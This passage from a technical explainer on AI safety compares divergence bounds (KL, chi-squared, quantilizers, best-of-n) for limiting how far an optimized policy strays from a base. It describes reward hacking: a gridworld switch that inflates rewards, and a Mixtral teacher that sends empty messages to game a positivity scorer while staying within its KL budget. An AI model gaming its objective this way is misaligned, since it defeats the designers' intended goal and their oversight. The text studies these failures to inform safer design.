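The first two rows have the same cap on P/Q, and the quantilizer gets the higher score, as Taylor's result requires. The first and third rows have the same KL, and best-of-16 scores slightly higher, but it allows some outputs to become 16 times as common, compared with 6.3 times in the third row.

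A cap on the ratio is much stronger than a KL budget of the same size. Suppose one base output in 100,000 contains fatal medical advice, and the objective happens to reward it. Best-of-16 would allow such advice in at most 16 outputs in 100,000, while a KL budget of 1.84 nats would allow it in about 20,000.

Because the χ² divergence is known, it can also be used directly in Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee. If scores are normally distributed under the base policy, best-of-16 raises the average score by 1.77 standard deviations. When the correlation between score and true reward is 0.8, the guarantee requires a gain of more than 1.62 standard deviations, so the true reward must improve by at least 0.19 standard deviations. When the correlation is 0.5, the 1.77 gain is too small to guarantee any improvement.

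The best q depends on how much hidden cost the base already has. Suppose the objective has a standard deviation of 1 under the base, and the average hidden cost is 0.1 in the same units. The guaranteed total is then the average score minus 0.1/q, which is 0.60 for the top half, 0.90 for the top fifth, 0.75 for the top tenth and −7.3 for the top hundredth. When the objective hardly varies across base outputs, using the base itself gives the best guarantee.

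The guarantee also depends on harm never being negative. *When to use quantilization* points out that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, no quantilizer has a guarantee. Suppose 1% of base outputs do 1,000 units of hidden good and another 1% do 1,000 units of hidden harm, so the average effect is zero. The top 10% could include all the harmful outputs and none of the beneficial ones, which would make its average effect −100.

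MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If a policy picks from the top half of actions at each of ten steps, the cap on the ratio for the whole sequence is 2^10, or 1,024. Selecting once from the top half of complete plans keeps the cap at 2. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to choosing a whole policy for an environment with finitely many states and actions, with an unknown penalty hidden in the reward.

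Selecting among complete outputs works only when someone can score them before using one. That is possible for text, molecules or simulated trips, but a real car can't drive up the ramp 16 times and keep the best attempt. The number of draws also limits the budget. Best-of-6 uses about 0.96 nats, which fits a 1-nat budget, but using 10 nats would take around 60,000 draws per output.

### What an exact budget leaves open

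*Modification-Considering Value Learning* used no discriminator in the gridworld test described in the first section. It estimated each occupancy measure from 1,000 runs, so gaming can't explain why there was often no suitable penalty weight. The test covered KL as well as chi-squared, and with KL, five of the eight combinations of gridworld and policy type had no suitable weight in any of the ten runs.

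Suppose a safe base policy has an observed reward of 0, a good policy has a reward of 4 at a divergence of 2, and an exploiting policy has a reward of 10 at a divergence of 4. The good policy beats the base only if the weight λ is below 2, and it beats the exploiting policy only if λ is above 3, so no weight selects the good policy. No positive weight works either if the exploiting policy is closer to the base than the good one is. In one of the gridworlds, diamonds earn 1 point per step and rocks lose 1, but flipping a switch changes the observed reward for rocks to 10. No weight worked in any run of that gridworld, for either divergence.

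The test compared three fixed policies, so training with a penalty might still find a good compromise. The choice of base probably matters too. Laidlaw and colleagues trained with a chi-squared occupancy penalty in a tomato-watering gridworld and reached a true reward of 9.17, compared with 8.54 for a policy trained directly on the true reward. The 2026 test used a different base in its tomato-watering gridworld, and a suitable chi-squared weight existed there in at most three runs out of ten.

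An exact budget can also limit distance from the wrong thing. The engineer often trusts a group of people, and the base is a model trained to imitate them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to the imitation may not keep a policy close to the people. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the imitation takes it 0.5% of the time because its training data couldn't rule it out. The KL of the people from the imitation is only 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the imitation has zero KL from it but infinite KL from the people.

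Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these explanations have the form "behave as before until event E, then maximize the objective". If E has never happened, such a program fits the data as well as the original does. It needs Δ more bits than the original to describe E, the objective and the search for a good policy. The imitator therefore gives this behaviour at least 2^−Δ of its total weight, and a policy that adopts it has a KL of at most Δ bits. If Δ is 30, that is about 21 nats, however long the policy then runs. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and they prove that this happens extremely slowly.

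Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and unmodified Mixtral played the student. They trained the teacher to maximize a separate model's score of how positive the student's replies were. A fixed penalty per token had failed because it was either too weak to stop a rewarding strategy or so strong that the policy learned nothing, so they built a network that can't exceed a given KL budget. They set the budget at 10 or 20 nats for the teacher's part of a 256-token transcript.

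With a 20-nat budget, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies, which score a neutral 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which the base model predicted more of them. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the transcript. With 10 nats, it sent empty messages less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the base model's conversations to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

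Every policy stayed within its budget. But Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. Since e^10 is about 22,000, they infer that the policy's divergence from real conversations was probably above 10 nats. Nobody counted such conversations, so this is an educated guess. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded for learning too little. It supports the claim that a policy can redirect an imitation towards simple behaviour with little divergence, but it doesn't test whether near-optimal policies are generally simple.

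The experiment also shows why per-token KL figures are misleading. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token, which sounds strict. But when Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations and kept the total budget fixed, empty messages stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20, even though the KL per token fell.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every explanation that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action 30%, 10% and 2%, the imitator uses 2%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would. A policy's KL from the imitator is then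 at least its KL from the people, so a budget on KL from the imitator also limits KL from the people. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models may be a step towards it, but they hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Choosing a bound

| What the engineer can compute | Which bound to use | How loose it is |
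| --- | --- | --- |
| Both models' token probabilities, for single responses | The sum of token log ratios, averaged over fresh responses | Exact for KL apart from sampling error; a sample can badly underestimate χ² |
| Both models' token probabilities, with tools or other speakers | The same sum over the model's own tokens | Exact for the KL between transcripts; an upper bound for their effects |
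| Both policies' action probabilities in a shared environment | The discounted sum of per-step KLs | Up to 1/(1 − γ) times too high; a χ² bound exists only for very small per-step changes |
| No densities, but fresh base outputs that can be scored before use | Best-of-n, or a random choice from the top fraction q | The cap on P/Q holds by construction; each output needs many base samples |
| Only recorded samples of the base | One of the first three bounds, with a learned imitation as the base | Sound for the imitation; no limit on the distance from the recorded behaviour |
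| Samples from both, but neither densities nor a usable imitation | No upper bound is available; a discriminator can only prove violations | The true divergence may be far above the measured value |
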